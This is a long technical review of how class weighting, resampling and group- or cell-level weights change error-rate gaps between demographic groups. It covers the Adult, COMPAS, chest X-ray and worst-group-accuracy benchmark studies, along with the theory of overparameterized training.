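The largest change is in the TNR gap on Adult, which equal opportunity doesn't measure. About 30% of the men in the data are high earners, compared with 11% of the women, so the odds of being a high earner are 0.44 for men and 0.12 for women. Balancing the classes multiplies both by 3.2, to 1.39 and 0.39. Only the men's odds are now better than even, so most of the new false positives are probably men.

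The other two datasets fit the same explanation less clearly. COMPAS has only 1.2 people who didn't reoffend for each one who did, so balancing hardly changes the weights, and the gaps barely moved. In the German data, the base rates of men and women are closer than in Adult, and both gaps narrowed. However, only 109 women have the rarer label, so a change of 5 percentage points in their rate is about five people.

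For logistic regression on Adult, SMOTE widened the TPR gap from 24 to 37 points in one paper and narrowed it from 32 to 27 in the other. These results conflict if Chakraborty and colleagues' groups are also men and women. Differences in data preparation could explain the conflict, since the direction of the change depends on where the threshold starts.

Only a test of the trained model can show whether the gap in error rates grew, but researchers sometimes infer a change in fairness from the training data alone. *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (2023) balanced a bank's marketing data by duplicating random positives. Only 15% of the 11,788 added examples came from the disadvantaged group, and the paper describes this as an increase in bias. But random duplication, like class weighting, leaves each group's share of the positives almost unchanged.

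### One weight for groups with very different base rates

Datta and Swamidass (2021) studied the same problem in *Fair-Net*, focusing on small groups. One of their baselines was a network trained on the Adult dataset with class weights computed without regard to race or sex. They compared it with Fair-Net, which computes the weights separately within each group and has a second output that gives calibrated probabilities.

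The two performed about equally well on the larger groups, but the class-weighted network had a lower F-score on Black people as a whole, and on Black men and Black women separately. This may be because the class weights are based on the whole dataset, which has about 3 low earners per high earner, so a high earner counts 3 times as much as a low earner. Among Black women there are 14.7 low earners per high earner, so even after weighting, the low earners have almost five times the total weight of the high earners.

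Separate networks for each group weren't the answer either, since they did badly on the small groups, which had too few training examples.

These results show that a network trained with class weights can still perform worse on a small group, but not that the weights caused the disparity, because the comparison doesn't include a network trained without them. Fair-Net also differs from the baseline in its architecture and parts of its loss. The paper reports the maximum F-score for each group, along with AUC and calibration error, but not TPR or TNR at a shared threshold. If "maximum" means the best value over all thresholds, the comparison also removes the main effect of class weights.

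### What the chest X-ray studies balanced

Two well-known chest X-ray studies documented gaps between groups, but neither tested class weights. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on three large collections, including a bigger release of the ChestX-ray8 data. They describe the loss as multi-label cross-entropy and mention no class weights. The average TPR gap between the sexes was 19 points in the ChestX-ray8 data, 7.2 in MIMIC-CXR, 6.2 in CheXpert, and 4.5 when they trained on all three together. In MIMIC-CXR, the average gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest TPR was 22.6 points. With six groups, one of them only 0.3% of the patients, the gap between the extremes is bound to be larger than a gap between two large groups.

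For each disease, *CheXclusion* used the threshold that gave the highest F-score for the positive class, rather than 0.5. If the probabilities are calibrated, that threshold is half the highest F-score, so it can't be above 0.5 and is usually well below it for a rare disease. Using it therefore has much the same effect as class weights. The paper reports large TPR gaps at these lowered thresholds, but it doesn't show whether lowering them widened or narrowed the gaps.

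The study also tested whether a group's true positive rate correlated with its share of the patients with each disease. Only 6 of 33 correlations were statistically significant. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that adding patients from a disadvantaged group may not be enough to close a gap.

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tested "Balanced ERM", which draws extra examples from smaller groups until all groups are the same size. This weights groups through sampling and ignores the label. On MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, none of the more complex methods they tested did better than Balanced ERM on the worst-off group. Methods designed to equalise error rates did so only by making predictions worse for every group. Neither finding measures the effect of weights based on the label.

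One of their results bears on class weights. The main task was to predict "No Finding", meaning no disease on the X-ray. At the same threshold, Black patients had a higher TPR and a lower TNR than White patients, although AUC and calibration error didn't differ significantly. Because the positive class is "healthy", the lower TNR means that the network missed disease more often in Black patients. This pattern is expected when two groups are at different points on similar ROC curves. The labels further complicate the result because software produced them, as in ChestX-ray8. In earlier work, that software's "No Finding" labels on MIMIC-CXR had an F-score of only 54.3% against radiologists' own labels.

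A much larger study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, August 2026), found that this pattern is common. It tested 133 models built on 13 public image networks, with more than 700,000 images. In one hospital, 107 of the models had a significant racial difference in false positive rate, with a median difference of 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. In another hospital, 54 models did, with a median difference of 6. Lotfinia and colleagues trace these differences to the threshold that all groups share, not to how well the models rank the images.

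The study didn't vary class weights. But adding them to an X-ray model acts like changing the shared threshold, so it would probably change the racial gap in false positives, even if AUC stays the same in every group.

Balancing groups can also narrow one error-rate gap while widening another. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia detector that produced more false positives for women. The remedy combined equal sampling of the sexes with adversarial training, which discourages a network from using features that reveal a patient's sex. The TNR gap narrowed, but the TPR gap widened because TPR rose more for men. Most of the effect came from the adversarial training, which alone left an AUC gap of 0.003 between the sexes, compared with 0.027 for balanced sampling alone.

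### Fraud, speech and hate speech

Recent studies in other fields are relevant but don't fully answer the question. *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk et al., 2025) used synthetic bank data in which 3.5% of applications from people aged 50 or over were fraudulent, compared with 1.0% of those from younger people. Without balancing, logistic regression was 99% accurate but detected almost no fraud. Sampling the training data so that half of the examples in each age group were fraudulent lowered accuracy to 76% and raised the true positive rate to 76%.

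That method removes the difference in base rates between the age groups, which class weights would preserve. The fairness measure, the share of older people flagged divided by the share of younger people flagged, fell from 53 to 1.3. These two ratios are not comparable, because the first is a ratio of two tiny numbers and the second seems to come from a different mix of test cases. After balancing, 76% of the flagged cases were fraudulent, but with 1.1% fraud and error rates like these, the share would be about 3%. The paper doesn't report separate TPR and TNR gaps.

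*EMO-Debias* (2025) varied the proportion of men and women in the training data for a model that recognises emotions in speech. As the imbalance grew to 1:40, accuracy fell and the gap in true positive rate between men and women rose steadily. The experiment didn't vary the class weights, so its evidence is about under-represented groups.

In hate-speech detection, one study measured the effect of class weights and another measured error-rate gaps between dialects. *HierSentNet* (2024) added class weights to logistic regression on a collection of tweets. The share of hateful tweets detected rose from 26.6% to 48.5%, and the share of merely offensive tweets mistaken for hateful ones rose from 1.5% to 5.0%. The paper reports these rates for all Twitter users together. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) compared dialects. Its detector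 was more likely to flag harmless text in African American English and more likely to miss abuse in White-aligned English. In the two-class version of the task, simple debiasing methods had no visible effect on this disparity.

Class weights increase false positives, and speakers of African American English already receive more of them than other speakers. If the additional false positives follow the same pattern, the gap in true negative rate (TNR) will widen. Testing this would require an experiment with both class weights and dialect labels.

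The newest research on weighting often sets the weights separately for each group, as Ionescu and colleagues did. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2024) does this to detect which groups a post is about.

The largest omission is that no published comparison of batch-level weights with unweighted training seems to report TPR and TNR by demographic group. *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (Zuo, Mak and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loss as ChestX-ray8's, up to scale, and builds on it to diagnose illnesses from speech and images. Its method is meant to equalise the losses on positives and negatives, not the error rates of different groups of people. In theory, batch-level weights should change the gaps between groups much as dataset-level weights of the same average strength do.

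### The measured changes side by side

The next table gives the gaps in percentage points, before and after balancing. A blank cell means that the study didn't report that figure.

| Study | Task and groups | Balancing | TPR gap | TNR gap | Average of the two | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | Tweets by race, 70% happy | Class weights and margin loss | | | 38 → 40 | |
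| Subramanian and colleagues | Tweets by race, 80% happy | Class weights and margin loss | | | 36 → 39 | |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Tweets by race, 90% happy | Class weights and margin loss | | | 30 → 38 | |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Income, groups not specified | Random oversampling by label | 24 → 34 | | | 83% → 75% |
| Dablain and colleagues | Income by sex, SVM | SMOTE by label | 31.1 → 32.6 | 6.7 → 29.3 | 18.9 → 30.9 | |
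| Dablain and colleagues | Reoffending by sex, SVM | SMOTE by label | 25.0 → 25.2 | 15.4 → 18.4 | 20.2 → 21.8 | |
| Dablain and colleagues | Credit by sex, SVM | SMOTE by label | 7.5 → 2.5 | 13.6 → 8.1 | 10.5 → 5.3 | |
| Yalcin and colleagues | Fraud by age, logistic regression | Equal labels within each age group | | | | 99% → 76% |
| *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* | Pneumonia by sex | Equal sampling of the sexes and adversarial training | Wider | Narrower | | |

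## What happens in large neural networks trained for a long time

Class weights act like a lower threshold when a classifier's scores follow the true probabilities. But a large neural network can fit every training example, and after enough training its loss on each one is close to zero. Multiplying a loss near zero by a weight of 9 changes very little, so networks with very different weights can end up making nearly the same predictions. Most people stop training before that point, and the effect of the weights on the worst-off cell depends heavily on when they stop.

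### Why the threshold account breaks down

The argument for a lower threshold was that the weights multiply the odds q/(1 − q), where q is the share of positives among examples that look identical to the classifier. This changes the best score only if q lies strictly between 0 and 1. Two photographs are almost never identical, and a network with enough parameters can give each training photograph its own score. Then q is 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative, so the odds are infinite or zero, and multiplying them by 9 has no effect. *Training Over-parameterized Models with Non-decomposable Objectives* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2021) proves, for any number of classes, that if all the training examples differ, multiplying the loss on one label by a constant doesn't change the scores that minimise the training loss.

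This result covers only the training examples. Predictions for new examples depend on where the model draws the boundary between the classes, and the theory is clearest for linear models. Suppose the training data are nine negatives with a measurement of 0 and one positive with a measurement of 2. The model gives a measurement x the log-odds k × (x − c), where c is the boundary and k is the steepness. Any boundary between 0 and 2 classifies all ten examples correctly, and a steeper model then has a lower loss, so training keeps increasing k. The best boundary for each value of k is:

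| Steepness k | Boundary without weights | Boundary with full weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

At first, the nine negatives push the unweighted boundary towards the single positive, and the weights correct this. As k grows, the unweighted boundary moves to the midpoint even without weighting. When the log-odds m in favour of the correct label are large, the loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying this loss by 9 is the same as reducing m by 2.2, which matters if m is 3 but not if it is 200. The weighted and unweighted models still differ by about 1.1 in log-odds, but most new examples have log-odds far from zero, so weighting changes few predictions.

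The midpoint is the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example on either side. When a linear model with many features can separate the data, gradient descent also approaches the maximum-margin boundary. That boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on how many there are or how much weight the loss gives them.

Class imbalance is still harmful in this limit. A class with few training examples is less likely to have one near the edge of its true range, so the midpoint tends to lie too far inside that range. Weights can't correct this because they don't add examples near the edge.

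### How slowly the weights fade

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the same thing happens in real networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, for 1,000 passes over the data. The class weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, there was no clear relationship between the two.

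The final networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the networks with different weights gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison slightly favors the differently weighted networks, because their figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which are more stable than single runs. It still suggests that a 256-fold weight affected the labels no more than the random starting point did. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal explanation based on margins.

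The effect of the weights can take much longer to fade than ordinary training lasts. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language network, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. People usually stop after three or four passes on a task like this, while the weights still affect the predictions.

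Some common training choices preserve part of the weighting's effect. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation, closely related to weight decay) limits the steepness, and in the example above would stop k at 5 or 10. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect in a residual network after 1,000 passes, though Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve it. The effect of a given weight ratio therefore depends on settings that people choose for other reasons, and it can be large in one network and almost absent in another.

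### Changing the margins instead of the weights

If training ends at the maximum-margin boundary, a method that favours the rare class has to change the margins. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, studied a loss with three adjustments for each label y:

ω_y × log(1 + e^(ι_y) × e^(−Δ_y × m))

Here m is the log-odds in favour of the correct label, ω_y is an ordinary class weight, ι_y is an additive shift and Δ_y is a multiplicative factor. The loss reduces to cross-entropy when ω = 1, ι = 0 and Δ = 1. Kini and colleagues prove that for linear models on separable data, ω and ι have no effect on the final boundary. Only the ratio of the two Δ factors, which sets the ratio of the margins, matters.

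In the example with ten measurements, a factor of 1/3 for positives and 1 for negatives moves the final boundary from 1 to 0.5, which is three times as far from the positive as from the negatives. The rare class needs the smaller factor because shrinking m forces the model to push those examples further from the boundary. Early in training, however, while all the log-odds are near zero, a factor of 1/3 acts like a weight of 1/3, so the rare class counts for less. Kini and colleagues therefore combine the factors with an additive shift that compensates during this early period.

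They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after making the largest classes 100 times the size of the smallest. These are the accuracies on a balanced test set:

| Loss | Class sizes fall gradually | Half of the classes are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| Additive shift | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Multiplicative factors | 79.6% | 73.3% |
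| Shift and factors together | 80.8% | 79.1% |

Ordinary weights gained 0.7 points in the first column, and the additive shift gained 8.9. Kini and colleagues tuned the last three methods on the same images they used to measure the reported accuracy, which exaggerates the advantage somewhat, but probably not by 8 points. The additive shift's large gain is more surprising, because the theorem implies that its effect should also vanish. Training probably stopped long before the limit the theorem describes.

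Narasimhan and Menon found a similar contrast between ordinary class weights and a loss with an additive shift based on the logarithms of those weights. They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave aeroplanes a larger weight than the other nine classes. All the networks reached almost zero training error. Ordinary weights raised accuracy slightly on aeroplanes and lowered it considerably on the other classes, while the shifted loss gave much better weighted accuracy.

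A simpler remedy is to adjust the outputs after training instead of changing the loss. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analysed linear classifiers on simulated data with more features than examples. Subtracting a constant from each class's output, with larger constants for common classes, corrected the imbalance well when they tuned the constants. With two classes, this is the same as moving the decision threshold.

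The earlier advice to train without weights and move the threshold therefore still holds, but the new threshold has to be chosen using held-out data because the base rate is no longer a reliable guide. If a network gives nearly every example a score above 0.999 or below 0.001, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 changes almost no predictions.

Mor and Carmon also warn about programs that have one output per class and multiply each output by its own factor. These factors have no effect on the final solution when there are two classes, and they can fail badly when there are three or more. Factors that depend only on the example's true label, as in the loss above, avoid this problem.

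Kini and colleagues also tried separate factors and shifts for each cell, on photographs of birds against different backgrounds. After 300 passes, worst-group accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 68.1% for the unweighted network. The average of the TPR and TNR gaps between backgrounds was 18.1 points, compared with 25.3 for the unweighted network. This method needs group labels for the training data, and class-level factors might not have the same benefit.

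### Four benchmarks and their smallest cells

Most experiments on worst-group accuracy use CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, which are grouped by whether the background is water or land. CivilComments contains toxic and non-toxic online comments, grouped by whether they mention an identity such as a religion or race. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and the pairs are grouped by whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "never".

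LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the number of training examples in every cell. These counts matter most for class weighting:

| Dataset | Common-class examples per rare-class example | Smallest cell of the rare class | Smallest cell of the common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.3 | 56 waterbirds on land | 184 landbirds on water |
| CelebA | 5.7 | 1,387 blond men | 66,874 men without blond hair |
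| CivilComments | 7.8 | 12,731 toxic comments without an identity | 90,337 non-toxic comments with an identity |

MultiNLI's three classes are almost equal in size, so the class weights are all close to 1. Its smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation.

Class weighting increases the total weight of a small cell if the cell belongs to the rare class, as blond men do in CelebA, and reduces it otherwise. In Waterbirds, full weights raise the weight on waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% of the total but lower the weight on landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%.

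### Gains with careful tuning

Idrissi and colleagues reported the early positive result in 2021. They balanced the classes by sampling, which has the same effect on average as dataset-level weights. For each method and dataset they tried 50 combinations of settings, ran each five times and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. These are the test results for worst-group accuracy:

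| Dataset | Unweighted | Class-balanced sampling | Cell-balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| Average | 73.5% | 76.2% | 78.4% |

Most of the benefit of class balancing comes from CivilComments, where it added 6.2 points. The 3.2-point gain on CelebA is within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.7 points for the unweighted networks. MultiNLI serves as a control because its classes are already equal, so balancing them should do nothing. The difference there was 0.4 points.

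Tuning affected worst-group accuracy far more than balancing did. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues' unweighted network had a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, while Sagawa and colleagues' unweighted network, described in the first section, had 41.1%. The class-balanced results were also sensitive to tuning. On CivilComments, the five best of the 50 combinations ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% with class-balanced sampling and only from 60.4% to 61.3% without it. Someone who tried only one plausible combination could easily have concluded that class balancing does harm.

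The tuning also relied on group labels in the validation data. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection in two other ways. In one, they chose the settings by average accuracy, which needs no group labels. In the other, they considered only networks with weak weight decay and no early stopping. The next table subtracts the drops they report from the averages above and adds two methods that discard data until the classes or cells are equal in size:

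| Training | Best settings, chosen with group labels | Chosen by average accuracy | No early stopping, weak weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 76.2% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Discarding data to balance classes | 69.6% | 45.2% | 61.1% |
| Cell-balanced sampling | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Discarding data to balance cells | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |

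Without group labels for validation, class-balanced sampling lost 13.1 points, almost five times what it had gained over unweighted training. Unweighted training lost 15.6 points, so class balancing was still ahead. Cell-balanced sampling needs group labels for every training example, yet it did worse than class balancing when neither had group labels for validation. If only a few thousand examples can have group labels, those labels are therefore more useful for validation than for training.

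### Collapse when training runs to completion

LaBonte and colleagues studied training without early stopping. They used ConvNeXt-V2, a recent image network, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for CivilComments. They trained until the average training loss was about 0.001 or lower, and ran each experiment three times. They compared unweighted training with training that used class weights, class-balanced sampling or a class-balanced subset of the data.

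On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training under both class weights and class-balanced sampling, and ended no better than without balancing. The paper shows the collapse only in graphs, so its exact size is unclear. The same pattern appeared on CelebA with two other families of image networks. The collapse did not occur on Waterbirds, where the classes are less imbalanced.

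LaBonte and colleagues believe the cause is overfitting to the smallest group in the rare class. In CelebA, a network trained with class-balanced sampling sees each photograph of a blond man 5.7 times as often as each photograph of a person without blond hair. Over long training, it can memorise those 1,387 photographs instead of learning what blond hair looks like on men, so that it classifies them all correctly in training but fails on new photographs of blond men.

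This explanation is plausible for CelebA but fits the other datasets less well. In CivilComments, the smallest toxic cell is not tiny, with 12,731 comments that make up 42% of its class. In Waterbirds, the smallest cell has only 56 photographs and should be the easiest to memorise, yet there was no collapse. The ratio between the classes may matter more than the size of the smallest cell. LaBonte and colleagues did not test the explanation by varying the two separately.

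Balancing the classes by discarding data did not make worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA. It reached 74.1%, the best result on this dataset. The balanced subset keeps all 24,267 blond people and an equal number of others. Blond men make up 2.9% of it, the same as their share of the total weight under class weighting, but the network sees each of them no more often than anyone else. On Waterbirds, the same method cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell.

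LaBonte and colleagues conclude that discarding data works unless the common class contains a small cell. Idrissi and colleagues' results suggest that it can also fail when every cell is large. On CivilComments, training on a class-balanced subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.2%, 10 points lower than unweighted training, although more than 11,000 comments should have remained in every cell. Discarding 87% of the non-toxic comments may have removed too much information.

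A mixture of the two methods avoids both extremes. It first discards common-class examples at random until the imbalance reaches a chosen ratio, then uses class-balanced sampling on the rest. With a ratio of 3:1 on CivilComments, it keeps about 91,500 of the 238,500 non-toxic comments and draws each toxic comment 3 times as often as a non-toxic one, instead of the 7.8 times needed without discarding. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on CivilComments (77.6%), and a ratio of 2:1 gave the best on Waterbirds (81.1%). On CelebA, the mixture reduced the collapse but did no better than the plain subset.

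LaBonte and colleagues also kept the whole dataset and sampled the classes at an intermediate ratio, which on average is like using weaker class weights. This worked less well than the mixture. Weaker weights may therefore not be enough to prevent the collapse in a network that trains to completion.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to limit overfitting is to train the whole network once, freeze everything except its last layer and retrain that layer on separate data. The last layer is a linear classifier that works on features from the rest of the network. Earlier research had found that this retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the separate data were balanced by class but not by group, so the gain seemed not to require group labels.

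Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced the gain from retraining to the mix of cells in the data. They varied the size of the smaller cell in each class from 5% to 100% of the larger one, separately for the first and second stages of training. Retraining tended to help only when the cells were better balanced in the second stage than in the first. When both stages had the same mix and no class balancing, retraining gave no clear improvement on any of the four datasets.

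This explains the earlier results in two ways. On Waterbirds, the retraining data came from the validation set, where landbirds are split 467 to 466 between land and water backgrounds and waterbirds 133 to 133. In the training set, the smaller group in each class is only 5% the size of the larger one. On CelebA and CivilComments, the first stage had used class-balanced sampling, so retraining started from a network whose worst-group accuracy had already collapsed, and much of the apparent gain came from recovering that lost accuracy.

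After class weights had lowered a network's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, class-balanced retraining of the last layer restored it to about the level of the best class-balanced network. The features must therefore have kept most of the information needed to recognise blond men, and much of the damage probably lay in how the last layer used those features. Retraining one layer also takes far less compute than retraining the whole network.

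Hill and colleagues found that weighting and sampling by cell can cause the same collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, so having group labels in the training data doesn't prevent it. Average accuracy stayed high and nearly the same for most methods, so someone who monitors only average accuracy would miss the collapse. The paper shares four authors with LaBonte and colleagues' paper, so it is not an independent replication. However, in Idrissi and colleagues' training curves, worst-group accuracy also peaks early and then declines under class-balanced and cell-balanced sampling.

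In the same experiments, the retrained last layer had not reached the maximum-margin boundary even after ten times the usual number of training steps. The theory predicts this slow convergence, since the distance to the boundary shrinks roughly as log(log t)/log t after t steps. The argument from separable data is therefore limited in practice, because networks rarely train long enough for the loss weights to become irrelevant, and worst-group accuracy can collapse before then.

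### Choosing when to stop

The positive and negative results mostly come from different points in training. Idrissi and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on the worst cell. LaBonte and colleagues kept the last version, but note that well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also conclude that class weights work if training stops early.

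The number of passes through the training data is a poor guide to when to stop training. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues stopped training their best class-balanced network after about 19 of 60 passes, while LaBonte and colleagues' networks collapsed within 20. The two teams used different networks, optimisers and learning rates, which affect how quickly a network fits its training data. On CivilComments, Idrissi and colleagues stopped training their best class-balanced network after about 4 passes, while LaBonte and colleagues trained for 20.

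A safer method is to save the network after every pass, measure its accuracy in each cell on validation data and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. If training accuracy is close to 100% in every cell while validation accuracy in the smallest one is falling, the network is memorising. The validation set needs enough people from the smallest cell. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, which is more than the gain from class balancing on that dataset. The highest of many such measurements is also partly luck, so a fair estimate requires a separate test set.

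Without group labels, the best available substitute for worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of the worse class, which in a binary task is the lower of TPR and TNR. LaBonte and colleagues used it to choose balancing methods and mixture ratios, and their choices matched those based on worst-group accuracy on all three imbalanced datasets. Idrissi and colleagues lost 13.1 points by selecting on average accuracy, which favours the common class, so part of that loss may be avoidable. However, LaBonte and colleagues didn't use worse-class accuracy to choose the stopping point or the learning rate.

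Raising worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. On CelebA, the group with the lowest accuracy is usually blond men, and accuracy on that group is the true positive rate (TPR) for men. If early stopping raises the TPR for women by the same amount, the TPR gap between men and women stays the same.

LaBonte and colleagues trained image networks and versions of BERT with 3 million to 109 million parameters. Worst-group accuracy generally improved with model size when they used a suitable balancing method, but stayed flat or fell when they used an unsuitable one or none. Current language models are far larger, with billions of parameters. A larger model can memorise a small cell more easily, which could make its worst-group accuracy collapse sooner. But it also starts with better features and may need only a pass or two over the data, so the collapse might not happen at all.

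## Choosing between weights by class, by group and by both

Class weights shift every group's log-odds by the same amount, so they often narrow one gap while widening another. Weights that depend on both group and label can shift each group's log-odds by a different amount, so they are a more direct way to shrink a gap. The versions in use differ in whether they also correct for a rare label, and in how far they close the gap by making the classifier worse for the group it served better.

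### Weights for each combination of group and label

The best-known weights of this kind come from Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They divide the share of the data that a cell would have if group and label were independent by the share it really has:

weight = P(group) × P(class) / P(group, class)

Their example has ten job applicants, five men and five women. The employer accepted four of the men and two of the women. If sex and outcome were independent, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. Each accepted man gets 0.75, each rejected woman 0.67 and the one rejected man 2. With these weights, the acceptance rate is 60% for both sexes.

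That is also the share of all applicants that the employer accepted. Kamiran and Calders' weights don't change the overall class balance, so a rare label stays rare, but they make it equally rare in every group. AIF360, an open-source library of fairness methods, includes these weights under the name "Reweighing".

*FairBalance* proposes weights that also balance the classes within each group. Larger groups keep more total weight, unlike in plain cell weighting. With K labels and an average weight of 1, the three formulas are:

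```
# n_cell[g, y] = examples with group g and label y
kamiran_calders = n_group[g] * n_label[y] / (n * n_cell[g, y])
fairbalance     = n_group[g] / (K * n_cell[g, y])
equal_cells     = n / (number_of_cells * n_cell[g, y])
```

The FairBalance weight equals Kamiran and Calders' weight multiplied by the ordinary class weight. A user can therefore equalize base rates across groups, make the rare label count more, or do both.

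The next table shows the options applied to the earlier example, which has two equal-sized groups, base rates of 20% in A and 5% in B, and a model that takes the group as an input. The weight ratio is the weight of a positive case divided by the weight of a negative case in the same group.

| Weights | Weight ratio, A | Weight ratio, B | TPR, A | TPR, B | TNR, A | TNR, B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
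| None, or by group | 1 | 1 | 62% | 32% | 95% | 99% | 92% |
| By class | 7 | 7 | 90% | 69% | 76% | 93% | 86% |
| Kamiran and Calders | 0.57 | 2.71 | 51% | 51% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Extra weight for B's positives only | 1 | 4.75 | 62% | 62% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Equal weight for all four cells | 4 | 19 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Group weighting has no effect here because the groups are the same size. It would still have no effect if the sizes differed, because it multiplies a group's positives and negatives by the same factor and this model can fit each group separately.

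Kamiran and Calders' weights close both gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but the classifier finds only about half of the positives in each group. Among 1,000 people from each group, it finds 102 of A's 200 positives, down from 124, and 26 of B's 50, up from 16. The drop in A's TPR accounts for more than a third of the narrowing of the TPR gap.

Weighting all cells equally gives both groups a TPR of 84%, as would FairBalance weights. But false positives among the 2,000 people rise from 43 without weights to about 278.

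The fourth row is a compromise that multiplies the weight of B's positives by 4.75, enough to give B the same weighted base rate as A, and leaves all other weights unchanged. B gains 15 true positives and 37 false positives, and nothing changes for A.

In this example, removing the group from the model's inputs is an even simpler way to close the gaps. An unweighted model given only the measurement makes the same predictions as one trained with Kamiran and Calders' weights, and adding class weights to it reproduces the last row. Removing the group works here because the measurement has the same distribution among the positives of both groups, and likewise among the negatives. Real features often reveal the group, however, and Kamiran and Calders found that removing the sensitive attribute doesn't always remove the disparity. They call this the redlining effect.

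### Gaps that remain when the weighted base rates match

All these weights correct for differences in base rates. If the base rates are equal, every one of Kamiran and Calders' weights is 1. They would therefore leave the gap unchanged in the earlier example, where both base rates are 12.5% and B's positives are harder to recognise. Equal cell weights would have the same effect there as class weights, which narrow the TPR gap but lower B's TNR below A's.

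A proof in *FairBalance* helps to explain this result. When logistic regression finishes training, the weighted sum of (score − label) is zero. If that also holds within each group, and the classes have equal total weight there, then in every group

mean score of positives + mean score of negatives = 1

Balancing fixes the sum of each group's two means but not how well the model separates the classes. Group A could have means of 0.8 and 0.2 and group B means of 0.6 and 0.4. The example behaves the same way with equal cell weights, since TPR plus false positive rate is 100% in both groups (84% + 16% in A and 73% + 27% in B). The average odds difference is therefore zero, although B has a lower TPR and TNR.

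The weights still helped on real data. *FairBalance* includes tests of logistic regression on the Adult income data and the COMPAS reoffending data, with four groups defined by sex and race. The gap here is between the groups with the highest and lowest TPR, and the figures are medians over 30 random splits of the data:

| Weights | Adult, TPR gap | Adult, accuracy | COMPAS, TPR gap | COMPAS, accuracy |
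|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 points | 85% | 23 points | 67% |
| Kamiran and Calders | 17 points | 84% | 11 points | 67% |
| FairBalance | 8 points | 81% | 7 points | 66% |
| Equal cells | 8 points | 81% | 10 points | 66% |

Kamiran and Calders' weights did nearly as well as the others on COMPAS but hardly changed the gap on Adult. One likely reason is that the two labels are almost equally common in COMPAS, so there was little class imbalance to correct. High earners are a minority in Adult, and only the other two methods give them more weight overall.

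Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, compared group weighting with cell weighting on seven datasets, using a small neural network. The gap in this table is the average of the TPR and TNR gaps, in points:

| Data and groups | No weights | By group | By cell | Accuracy, no weights → by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 12.3 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 96.9% → 92.7% |
| German credit, age | 19.6 | 36.2 | 42.8 | 76.0% → 76.0% |
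| Law students, sex | 16.0 | 26.3 | 13.3 | 90.6% → 77.1% |
| Adult income, sex | 20.2 | 19.4 | 10.9 | 84.2% → 80.3% |
| COMPAS, race | 28.2 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 62.0% → 59.2% |
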